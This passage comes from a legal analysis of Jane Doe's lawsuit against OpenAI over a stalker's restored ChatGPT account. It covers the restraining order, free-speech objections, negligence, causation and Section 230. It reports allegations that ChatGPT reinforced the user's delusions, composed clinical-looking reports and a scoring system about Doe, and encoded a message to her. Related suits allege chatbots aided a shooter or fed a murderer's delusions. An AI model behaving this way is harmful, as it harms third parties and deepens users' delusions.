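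OpenAI says it suspended the user's accounts on April 8, but Doe's lawyers write that it agreed to do so only after they gave notice of their motion on April 9. OpenAI may have blocked the user on April 8 and told Doe's lawyers the next day. The difference matters a little because the user was about to leave custody and could have logged in.

In a press statement that Bloomberg Government published on April 10, OpenAI said it was reviewing Doe's filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts". The rest of the statement covered training ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm conversations and direct people to real-world support. OpenAI responded in general terms to the allegation that its model feeds delusions, but did not address the weapons flag, the rejected appeal or the reinstatement.

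The user had already hinted in his emails that he had more than one account, and OpenAI's use of the plural "accounts" makes this more likely, although a spokesperson might use the plural before knowing the number. If he did have several, permanently deactivating the flagged account in August 2025 might not have kept him off ChatGPT.

### What did Doe ask for, and what did she get?

Doe's lawyers filed their application on Friday, April 10. They also wanted the judge to schedule a hearing on a preliminary injunction, which could keep the user off ChatGPT for as long as the lawsuit lasted. The judge, Harold Kahn, ruled the following Monday. Bloomberg Government reported two orders from the hearing. They cover only part of what Doe had requested:

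| Order Doe sought | What OpenAI had offered | What Kahn reportedly ordered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut off the user's access to ChatGPT and all other OpenAI products | Suspend his accounts, pending a review | Keep them suspended until May 6 |
| Make sure he has not created new accounts | Unspecified steps against new accounts | Nothing reported |
| Notify Doe if he tries to use ChatGPT | No known commitment | Nothing reported |
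| Notify the police and other potential victims if OpenAI has reason to think he is a threat | No known commitment | Nothing reported |
| Preserve his chat logs and account records and give them to Doe | No known commitment | Give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17 |

Doe's lawyers also asked for evidence from OpenAI before the next hearing, although the two sides normally exchange evidence over many months. They wanted the company's internal communications about the flag and the reinstatement, and its records on her Notice of Abuse. The chat logs probably wouldn't show why someone at OpenAI restored the user's access. There is no report that Kahn granted the request.

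Where the table is marked "nothing reported", Kahn may have refused the request, put it off until May or left it to the lawyers to work out. The text of his order does not appear to be public. The main accounts of the hearing are a Bloomberg Government article and a post on The Volokh Conspiracy by Eugene Volokh, who relied on a research assistant's notes.

When deciding on a restraining order, California judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win her case and how much she would suffer without the order compared with how much the defendant would suffer under it. A strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other. A request for an emergency order also needs sworn testimony from someone with personal knowledge of the danger. Doe supplied this in her declaration, where she described the voicemails and texts and swore that she was "petrified" of what the user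 might do after his release.

Her lawyers relied on her negligence claim and argued that the balance of harm was entirely on her side. "The cost of complying with a TRO [temporary restraining order] is zero," Edelson PC wrote. That is nearly true of the suspension, which OpenAI had already carried out. It is also fairly close to true of the chat logs, because the company stores them and, as the lawyers pointed out, already had to preserve them for the lawsuit.

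The other requests would have been much harder for OpenAI to carry out than the two orders Kahn reportedly made. To warn potential victims, someone at OpenAI would have had to read a huge number of conversations and decide which hostile remarks were threats. The lawyers argued that OpenAI had already promised such warnings in its letter to Canada about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but the letter's promises concern police referrals and repeat offenders, not warnings to victims. Keeping someone from opening new accounts is also difficult, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed.

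After the ruling, Doe's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in a statement that the judge had taken less than one business day to do "what OpenAI refused to do for months". That is fair if the months are counted from Doe's November report. But OpenAI had suspended the accounts several days before the hearing, so the ruling only kept it from restoring the user's access before May 6, as Wade-Scott had worried it might.

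The ruling is weak evidence of who will win the case. Kahn only had to find that Doe had a reasonable chance of proving that OpenAI had been negligent. Because OpenAI had already blocked the user, the judge may also have seen little harm in making it keep the block in place for three weeks, whatever he thought of her claims.

### How useful were the chat logs for Doe's safety?

Doe's lawyers called the logs "especially critical to understanding what the User is planning". They wanted the logs so they could seek another protective order and persuade the police and prosecutors to act. They could also search the logs for the names of other targets and warn those people themselves, which might partly make up for the lack of an order about potential victims.

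The logs were less likely to contain his current plans. Police had arrested him in January, and OpenAI suspended his accounts on or about the day the court ordered his release. Unless he had access to ChatGPT in custody, almost everything in the logs was at least three months old. They might show whom he had fixated on in 2025, and perhaps whether "Violence list expansion" was a list of people, but not where he was in April.

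Dupré reports in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* that Wade-Scott thought OpenAI could help reveal where the user was and what he was planning. A failed login attempt might have helped locate him, because online services usually record the network address behind each attempt. Doe had asked for an order requiring OpenAI to tell her about such attempts. Of the requests the judge is not reported to have granted, this one might have been the most useful for her immediate safety.

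### Can a court order someone off ChatGPT?

At the hearing, OpenAI argued that the order might violate the user's free speech rights under the First Amendment. The only public description of its argument is in the assistant's notes, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes as a rough summary.

OpenAI relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social media sites open to children. The Court accepted that a state could forbid specific conduct, such as using a website to contact a child, but North Carolina's law also cut offenders off from news, job listings and ordinary conversation. OpenAI similarly argued that blocking Doe's ex-boyfriend from ChatGPT "for any purpose" would prevent uses unrelated to harassment, such as looking up information.

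The comparison is imperfect because North Carolina's law applied to everyone on its register, whatever they had done online, and covered many of the most popular sites. Doe wanted to keep one man away from one company's products because he had allegedly used them against her. He would still have had email, social media and other companies' chatbots.

In another respect, OpenAI's argument is stronger than the one in *Packingham*. The people on North Carolina's register had criminal convictions, while the criminal court had just dismissed the felony charges against this user without a trial. Doe had also asked for a ban covering every use of every OpenAI product.

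A narrower order could have required OpenAI to stop him from generating material about Doe while leaving him free to use ChatGPT for other purposes. It might not have worked, because he could have written about his ex-girlfriend without naming her, and OpenAI would have had to monitor his conversations to enforce the rule. A complete block is cruder, but it is much easier to check whether OpenAI has complied.

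### Does it matter that the user was not there?

Volokh agreed that the order raised "serious First Amendment concerns" and added that the user was not a party to the lawsuit and had no chance to speak at the hearing. Before the ruling, he had pointed out on The Volokh Conspiracy that Doe's lawyers did not discuss the user's speech rights in their application. He understood from his assistant that the judge didn't discuss them either.

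The legal test compares the harm to the plaintiff with the harm to the defendant, and the user was neither. He would lose something without ChatGPT, even if it had mostly encouraged his delusions, but Doe's lawyers could leave that out and still say that the order would harm nobody. Only OpenAI had a reason to raise his interests in court. It was in an awkward position to do so, because it had already blocked him itself and Doe was suing it for letting him back in.

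OpenAI's position was consistent, though. The First Amendment limits the government, so a private company can close a customer's account without violating it. When a court orders the closure, the government is restricting the customer's access, even though the company carries out the order.

Volokh cites two Supreme Court cases on this point. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had pressured book distributors to stop selling titles it disliked. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a New York official had allegedly pressured insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The Court held that officials cannot get around the First Amendment by pressuring a private company to suppress speech for them.

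Both cases involved officials who allegedly used threats and informal pressure instead of going to court, but Kahn ruled openly after hearing from OpenAI's lawyers. So the cases support Volokh's claim that the First Amendment applies to an order like this one, but they don't show that the order was unconstitutional.

On April 13, the difference between OpenAI's decision and the court's had little practical effect on the user, because he had no access either way. But the court's decision prevented OpenAI from restoring his access until May 6, even if the company finished its review and concluded that he was harmless.

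Volokh thought an emergency order of this kind might be justified, especially if a court had found that the person had committed a crime and was seriously mentally ill. In this case, the criminal court had found the user incompetent to stand trial but had not found that he had committed a crime. Courts can also restrict the speech of people in jail or psychiatric custody, but that justification for an order was weaker here because the court had ordered his release.

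Volokh also asked whether a judge could cut someone off from Gmail for the same reason. Most people would probably find that more drastic, because losing email can mean losing contact with friends, employers and doctors. But the user contacted Doe by email, phone and text, so blocking his email might have interfered with the harassment more directly than blocking ChatGPT.

### Doe's case for the order

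In their application, Doe's lawyers did not answer the free-speech objection, but they stressed facts that suggest an answer: the user had already threatened her, a court had just ordered his release, and the suspension affected only his use of OpenAI's products.

There was strong evidence that he was dangerous, including Doe's sworn declaration. Her lawyers also told The Volokh Conspiracy that he "made immediate contact with her" after his release and that she had hired armed security. Wade-Scott said he had threatened her again. These statements were not sworn, but her lawyers would have taken a serious risk by inventing them during an emergency proceeding.

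The evidence that ChatGPT would make him more dangerous was weaker. Edelson PC called it "a certainty" that he would return to the chatbot immediately, and he probably would have, given how much time he had spent on it and how hard he had fought to get his account back. But nobody could be certain what he would do with it after three months in custody, and he did not need it to call or text her.

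The availability of other chatbots weakens both sides' arguments. If he could easily switch to one, the order did little to harm his freedom of speech or to protect Doe. The suspension might still have helped if he was attached to ChatGPT itself. It had the history of his research, and he believed that it had listened to him when nobody else would. A new chatbot would not have known his theories or his version of the breakup unless he explained them again.

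Doe could also have asked for a protective order against the user himself, and her lawyers said they planned to seek another one. A judge would normally have let him respond before issuing a long-term order, and could have barred him from using any chatbot to write about her. That would be fairer to him than a suspension and would apply whichever company's chatbot he used. But it would work only if he obeyed it, whereas OpenAI could enforce a suspension without his cooperation.

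The case for blocking him for three weeks was fairly good. He had recently been freed and was allegedly threatening Doe again, and OpenAI had already decided to block him. A permanent court-ordered ban would be much harder to justify without hearing from him or a lawyer representing him.

Doe wants other permanent orders that would affect far more people. According to Bloomberg Government, she is asking the court to stop OpenAI from providing therapy through ChatGPT, to prohibit diagnostic-style psychological analyses of identifiable people, and to require safeguards against reinforcing delusions. The ban on psychological analyses could have prevented the reports about her, but it might also stop someone from asking ChatGPT whether an abusive partner shows signs of a personality disorder. Nothing in the coverage of the April 13 hearing suggests that Kahn considered these requests.

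### What has happened since April 13?

The public record of the case largely ends with Kahn's order. No filing or news report has surfaced showing whether he issued a preliminary injunction on May 6, whether OpenAI delivered the chat logs by April 17, or whether it has filed a formal answer or a motion to dismiss.

The restraining order was due to expire at the May hearing unless the judge extended or replaced it. He may have issued a longer injunction, or OpenAI may have agreed to keep the accounts suspended, which would have left the two sides little to argue about. Without an order or an agreement, OpenAI would have been free to restore the user's access again, though it would have had very good reasons not to. It is unknown whether the user can use ChatGPT today.

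Later filings may be hard to find if the case has been renamed. Doe's lawyers told The Volokh Conspiracy in April that they expected to drop the pseudonyms once the user was back in custody. Volokh was not persuaded that a pseudonym protected Doe from a man who already knew who she was. He decided not to oppose their use for a few weeks, but said he might if it lasted longer.

The user's own situation is just as unclear. Doe's lawyers write in one part of their application that he left custody on April 8 and in another that the court had "now ordered" his release. By April 13 they described him as free and expected the police to arrest him again "shortly", but they did not explain why. One possible reason is the separate misdemeanor warrant, since their account of the dismissal mentions only the felony case. No public report says whether he was arrested again or has received treatment.

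The lawsuit may also have moved to another judge. California has grouped similar suits against OpenAI into a single proceeding, ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, so that one judge can manage the early stages of cases that would otherwise proceed separately in different counties. The list of suits in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) includes four from Los Angeles and one from San Francisco. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, the suits concern GPT-4o and raise common questions of law and fact. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs on August 4.

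The court ordered the coordination before Doe sued, so her case was not in the original group. Courts can add later cases, but there is no public sign that anyone has added hers. Her case would fit in some ways, because she also blames GPT-4o's design and sued in the same court. But the coordinated plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT led its users to suicide or self-harm, while Doe says it helped someone else harm her. Joining them could give her lawyers access to shared evidence about how OpenAI built GPT-4o. It could also delay the questions about the flag and the reinstatement, which matter to her case but not to most of the others.

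OpenAI's arguments in another lawsuit may indicate how it will defend this one. A widow has sued the company in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

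The First Amendment has come up there too. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow accused OpenAI of using it to protect its own conduct, whereas at the April hearing in Doe's case, OpenAI was defending the user's right to use ChatGPT. If OpenAI raises both arguments against Doe, the court will have to consider them separately, because the user's right to use a chatbot does not settle whether OpenAI is responsible for what the chatbot writes.

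## Could OpenAI be liable for restoring the account?

OpenAI could be liable to Doe, but restoring the account would be a weak basis for liability on its own. When OpenAI restored it in August 2025, it had flagged the account over weapons but, as far as the public evidence shows, had no clear warning about Doe. She gave OpenAI that warning on November 13. Her allegations about the period after that are mostly that OpenAI failed to act, and courts are less likely to impose liability for inaction. Her best argument is that OpenAI kept providing ChatGPT to a user whose access it had already cut off once, even after his victim had identified him.

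Doe makes six claims in Edelson PC's complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026): negligent entrustment, negligence, defective design, failure to warn under product liability law, negligent failure to warn, and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. The entrustment and negligence claims depend most on the flag, the reinstatement and her ignored report. The negligent failure-to-warn claim relies on them in part, because she faults OpenAI for issuing no "corrective warning" after the flag. The other claims mainly concern how GPT-4o behaves with all users.

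### Negligent entrustment

The standard example is a man who lends his car to a friend he knows to be a dangerous driver. If the friend hits a pedestrian, she can sue the owner for his own carelessness in handing over the keys. California's standard jury instruction for these cases has five elements:

| What the pedestrian must prove | How it would apply to Doe |
| --- | --- |
| The friend drove negligently | The user harassed her with ChatGPT's help, which the reports she filed support |
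| The defendant owned or controlled the car | OpenAI controlled the account, which it closed and reopened within about a day |
| The defendant knew or should have known that the friend was unfit to drive | Doubtful in August, much stronger after November 13 |
| The defendant let him drive | OpenAI restored his access and apparently left it in place after her report |
| His unfitness was a substantial factor in the harm | Plausible for any later reports, harder for the threats |

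It is unclear whether the rule covers an online service. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American injury law that California courts often follow, applies it to anyone who supplies a "chattel", meaning a movable object such as a car or a gun. OpenAI let the user run software on the company's computers, which is more like letting someone use a machine in your workshop than handing over an object.

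That shouldn't defeat the claim. The *Restatement* has a related rule for people who let someone use a thing under their control when they should know that person is likely to endanger others. OpenAI also had more control than someone who lends a car, because it could cut off the user's access remotely, while a car owner would have to find the car to take it back.

The kind of harm is a bigger problem. The *Restatement* makes a careless supplier liable for physical harm, but Doe's main injuries are emotional distress, damage to her reputation and lost business. A court would have to extend the rule to cover them.

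The court would also have to decide whether ChatGPT is more like a car or a telephone. Few people would expect a phone company to pay damages for restoring service to a man who then made threatening calls. Doe can answer that a phone company only carries its customers' words, whereas ChatGPT allegedly composed the reports, invented the scoring system and made the result look clinical.

A Florida court may consider the question first. The lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University also includes a claim for negligent entrustment, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*. A ruling there would not bind a California judge, but lawyers on both sides would cite it.

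### Does OpenAI have to protect a stranger from its customer?

To prove ordinary negligence, Doe has to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care, breached it and caused her harm. The duty is probably the hardest of these to establish. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else. The main exceptions are for a defendant who helped create the danger and for one who has a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person.

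Edelson PC relies on the exception for creating a danger. In its application for the restraining order, the firm quotes *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), in which an officer directed a speeding car to stop in the center median of a freeway, where a truck hit it. The court held that the officer owed the passengers reasonable care because he had put them where other drivers could foreseeably injure them.

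The passengers would have been safer if the officer had left them alone, but Doe can't claim quite the same about OpenAI. If OpenAI had never flagged the account, the user would have had ChatGPT throughout. On this view, the deactivation unintentionally protected Doe for a day or two, and the reversal put her roughly back where she had been on August 27.

A car owner who took the keys from a drunk friend and gave them back an hour later could make the same excuse, but it would fail because the car is his. OpenAI likewise owned the product, charged for it and could stop supplying it at any time. Restoring access therefore looks more like creating a risk than failing to prevent one, at least for the reports ChatGPT helped to write, though the voicemails are much harder to describe that way.

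*Modisette v. Apple* (2018) is a useful precedent for OpenAI. A driver using Apple's FaceTime video app crashed into a family's car and killed a child. The family argued that Apple should have used technology it had designed to lock drivers out of the app, but a California appeals court held that Apple owed them no such duty. OpenAI's situation differs in that it had a report about this particular user, while Apple knew nothing about the driver.

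### Is OpenAI like a therapist?

The best-known California case on special relationships is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified. Campus police briefly detained the patient, but nobody warned her, and about two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient seriously endangers someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person.

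Edelson PC does not cite *Tarasoff* in its application. But in the complaint's unfair competition claim, it alleges that ChatGPT acted as the user's "de facto psychologist and therapist", which could support a comparison to *Tarasoff*.

In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI has already denied having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that the company filed its motion to dismiss weeks before a less redacted version became public on December 7.

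OpenAI has a good argument that it is unlike a therapist, who knows each patient and is trained to judge how dangerous they are. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of customers, and its staff see only a tiny part of what customers write. But it does employ people to read alarming conversations and decide whether to call the police, which an ordinary software company does not do.

Doe might not win even if a court treated OpenAI as a therapist. A California statute later limited therapists' liability for failing to protect someone to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Doe's November report did not mention such a threat. Her lawyers allege that the user later had ChatGPT encode a threat in the Base64 message of December 31, but in that message he wrote only that she had disappeared and that he had no evidence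 she was alive. A court might not treat that as a serious threat of violence, so she would probably need to find a clearer one in the chat logs.

OpenAI also denies a duty to warn in the Florida State University case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans, Law360 reports. The alleged facts there are worse for the company in one respect. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that state authorities said ChatGPT gave the gunman information about when and where he would find the most victims, and about guns and ammunition. But that suit, as reported, doesn't involve a victim who had already named the user to OpenAI and asked for a ban. From November on, Doe's report makes it much harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known.

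A duty to warn Doe would also raise a privacy problem. Where it applies, the federal Stored Communications Act lets a company disclose the contents of messages to the authorities in a life-threatening emergency, but it has no matching exception for warning a private person. OpenAI cited the Act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge chat logs sealed. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on December 3, 2026, that OpenAI had not shown the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the Act prevented it from warning someone like Doe.

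Doe could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty when its support agent wrote that it was "carefully reviewing" her report. Someone who volunteers to protect another person can be liable for doing it carelessly, especially if that person relies on the help. But the complaint doesn't allege that Doe put off any other precaution because she trusted OpenAI, and she had sent the same report to the police and the FBI.

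### What did OpenAI know?

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI had "actual knowledge" that the user was dangerous when it restored his access, because its systems had flagged him and the company had "carefully" upheld the flag. But a weapons flag doesn't establish that a user is stalking his ex-girlfriend.

The difference matters because a careless person is generally liable only for the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. In a common textbook example, an adult hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks someone's toe. The adult is not liable for the broken toe, because the adult was careless in risking a shooting. If the only reason not to restore the account was that the user might build a weapon, Doe's humiliation over a fake psychological report is a different kind of harm.

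She can overcome this if whoever restored the account read chats about her. She could also argue that they should have read them, because the test for negligence includes what a reasonable company would have discovered, and it is reasonable to expect someone lifting a ban for mass casualty weapons to look beyond the flagged passage. That argument would be stronger if a quick search of the account would have turned up the reports, and weaker if a reviewer had to read thousands of hours of material about breathing.

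By November, Doe had told OpenAI who she was, who was stalking her and what tool he was using. California courts give a lot of weight to whether a victim was identified. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighborhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, partly because the threat did not identify a victim.

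Edelson PC also relies on the fact that this conduct broke OpenAI's usage policies. A jury could treat the policies as evidence of what a careful company would do, but a company is not automatically negligent for breaking its own rules. If it were, companies would have a reason to keep their policies vague.

### Did restoring the account cause the harm?

The user was already harassing Doe when OpenAI flagged him, so she has to show that restoring his account made the harassment worse. Under California law, a defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial one. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it usually doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it.

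The day after Doe filed the lawsuit, Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in the case, told the Daily Journal that the causation was "very attenuated" and the claims "perhaps a bridge too far". He was commenting on the lawsuit as a whole. Nathan Mubasher, another outside lawyer quoted in the article, thought the decision to restore the account was "significantly harder to defend" than ChatGPT's behavior. The two opinions are compatible because Mubasher was discussing fault rather than causation, and a decision can be careless without changing the outcome.

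Tauler's objection has more force for some of Doe's injuries than others:

| Harm | When | Would keeping the user off ChatGPT have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports he had already sent | Before August 29, 2025 | No |
| Any reports he made after regaining access | Dates unclear | Probably, unless he switched to another chatbot |
| Encoded message to Doe and her family | December 31 | Only slightly, because free websites can encode text |
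| Threatening voicemail and text | December 31 and January 6, 2026 | Only if further chats had made him more dangerous |

Doe's lawyers argue that further chats made the user more dangerous, and that OpenAI's apology convinced him he had been right. That is plausible, but proving it would require the chat logs and probably a psychiatrist's testimony. His condition could also have worsened without ChatGPT. The apology is an awkward basis for liability because OpenAI would have owed him the same apology if the flag was a false alarm.

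The user's crimes would not automatically relieve OpenAI of responsibility. If a company's conduct was careless because it created a danger of a crime, the company can't avoid liability just because somebody committed that crime. Doe still has to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the user's crimes.

OpenAI's description of the Tumbler Ridge shooter suggests it might argue that a ban would have achieved little because Doe's ex-boyfriend could have switched to another AI model. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says that after ChatGPT gave a series of safety-conscious answers, the shooter complained about the newer version and planned to use another AI model. The shooter's use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent, but the attack still happened.

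Doe's injuries also make her claim harder to win. In *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1993), the California Supreme Court explained that people can usually recover for purely emotional harm only if the defendant's carelessness threatened physical injury, not just money or property. Doe's fear of being killed fits this rule better than her humiliation over the reports, but the humiliation is the harm she can most easily connect to ChatGPT. Her lawyers will need to show that OpenAI's conduct also put her in physical danger.

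If Doe proves all this, OpenAI may still pay only a fraction of her losses. Under California's Proposition 51 (1986), a negligent defendant generally pays only its own share of damages for emotional suffering and other noneconomic harm. A jury could assign 90 percent of the blame to the user, even though he is not a party to the suit, and 10 percent to OpenAI. Doe would probably struggle to collect the rest from him.

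### Do Section 230 or the First Amendment protect OpenAI?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It is the main reason victims often can't sue a social network over an abuser's posts.

In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's ex-boyfriend posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs, and a Yahoo employee promised to have them removed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked her negligence claim but let her pursue a claim based on the promise. Doe received no assurance as firm as that, so this exception would not help her much.

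But Yahoo's customer had made the profiles himself, whereas ChatGPT allegedly wrote the reports about Doe. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create. During the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text generated by AI would fall outside the law's protection, but the Court did not decide that question. OpenAI could respond that the user supplied the accusations and ChatGPT only organized them, but that would be hard to argue about a twelve-part scoring system if ChatGPT devised it.

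Section 230 also applies poorly to the threats. The user made them by phone, and Doe is suing over OpenAI's decision to keep supplying him with software, not over anything it published. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the same federal appeals court allowed a woman to sue a modeling website for failing to warn her about two men who were using it to find rape victims. The site could have warned her without removing anyone's posts.

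OpenAI cited Section 230 and disputed causation in a November 25, 2025 filing in the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager, according to Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case*. A federal judge in California relied on the same law to dismiss claims about fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's store, as Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports. But those apps came from other developers, while ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product.

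OpenAI could also raise a separate First Amendment defense. Its argument in April was about the user's right to use ChatGPT, but it could also argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech. That would help more against the design claim than against the negligent entrustment claim, because restoring an account is a business decision. The First Amendment also doesn't protect speakers from liability for every injury their words cause. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had led teenagers to race each other on a freeway and cause a fatal crash.

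### How have courts ruled in similar cases?

No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI must protect a third party from a ChatGPT user. The most relevant early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence. The judge found that she had adequately alleged a duty because the company had released a product that created a foreseeable risk. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

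*Garcia* helps Doe only to a point. The injured person in that case was the chatbot's user, whereas Doe was a stranger to OpenAI until she wrote to it. The judge also applied Florida law and had to assume the mother's allegations were true.

A case closer to Doe's involves Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. On April 13, 2026, the day of Doe's hearing, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had objected to the family's separate state lawsuit on behalf of his mother's estate. Seeborg was deciding whether both suits could go ahead, so his ruling doesn't show whether OpenAI owed the mother a duty. The state suit raises that question more directly, because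 the mother, like Doe, was the target of someone else's delusions.

The coordinated cases in San Francisco may produce the first detailed California rulings. The court grouped twelve suits in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more in October and expect them to join the group. Most of these plaintiffs are ChatGPT users or their families, so a ruling in their favor would help Doe's design claim but might not settle whether OpenAI owes anything to third parties.

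Corley's decision on the Tumbler Ridge motion could be more useful to her. Corley is a federal judge, so the decision would not bind the state court, but it would concern an account that OpenAI had flagged and people a user had hurt.

The lawsuits against social media companies also offer some guidance. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected the product liability claims but let a negligence claim proceed despite the companies' arguments about Section 230 and free speech. In March 2026, a jury in the first test trial found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube and substantially contributed to the plaintiff's mental health problems. Tauler told the Daily Journal that Doe's lawyers seemed to be "cribbing" from that litigation.

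That plaintiff had used the products herself, and courts have been less receptive to some plaintiffs who hadn't. A California appeals court refused to revive negligence claims by four school districts over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The districts' losses were much less direct than the harm to Doe from stalking, but the decision shows that non-users may lose even where users have won.

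### Would liability punish companies for checking flags?

If plaintiffs can use a flag to prove that a company knew about a danger, the company might prefer not to look for dangerous users. It might also refuse to reverse any serious ban, even a mistaken one, to avoid being sued for restoring the account. Most flags for a rare crime may be false alarms, in which case that policy would lock out more innocent people than dangerous ones.

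Congress has dealt with a similar problem before. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as a publisher partly because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave other services a reason to stop moderating, and Congress passed Section 230 the following year largely in response.

The worry that liability would discourage monitoring is serious, but it applies mainly to a rule that would make OpenAI liable whenever a restored user hurts someone. Negligence law asks whether the company took reasonable care. OpenAI would have a good defense if its reviewer read the flagged chats, found that they were about breathing exercises and restored the account, even if the user later turned violent, but not if the reviewer restored the account without reading them. Switching off monitoring also wouldn't fully protect the company, because Doe can sue over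 what it should have known as well as what it knew.

Judges can take these incentives into account. When California courts decide whether to make an exception to the usual duty of care, they weigh how foreseeable the harm was against the burden on the defendant and the consequences for everyone else. A judge could decide that companies need room to correct false alarms and still hold that they must investigate a credible report from a stalking victim.

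That would leave Doe with the claim about her November report, which creates much less of a problem for safety monitoring because it doesn't depend on the flag. A company that ignored such reports to avoid learning about dangerous users would give plaintiffs better evidence against it.

### What does Doe want OpenAI to change?

Doe is asking for damages, including punitive damages, and for permanent changes to how OpenAI operates. Punitive damages would be hard to win over the reinstatement. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved or approved the conduct. A careless decision by a reviewer or support agent probably wouldn't meet those requirements.

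Besides the limits on therapy and psychological reports, she wants the court to require OpenAI to:

- restrict, suspend or terminate access for users whose behavior is dangerous or escalating
- promptly escalate and review credible reports of stalking, harassment and threats
- preserve safety flags and act on them, and not disregard or reverse them "without documented review and justification"
- disclose the risks of psychological dependency and of reinforcing delusions
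- submit to independent monitoring and periodic audits

Doe could seek these orders through her unfair competition claim, but she would have to prove that OpenAI's practices cost her money or property. She alleges that they damaged her business. The court would also have to be willing to supervise a company's safety procedures for years, which judges are often reluctant to do.

The rule about reversing flags is the most practical of these requests. It would let OpenAI correct false alarms, as long as someone recorded what they had checked and why the flag was wrong. It would also address much of the worry about punishing companies, because a careful reviewer would have a record to show a jury. Preserving the flag would leave "Mass Casualty Weapons" in a wrongly accused customer's file, but OpenAI could reduce that unfairness by keeping the explanation next to the flag.

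As drafted, the request is too broad because it covers every safety flag and policy violation. OpenAI would have to write a justification for clearing a misread joke as well as a suspected weapons project. A court could limit the request to flags for violence, weapons and threats to other people. The request is also too weak because it doesn't specify who must review the account or how much of it they must read. OpenAI could comply with a note saying the chats contained nothing about weapons, even if the reviewer who wrote it had never opened the chats about Doe.
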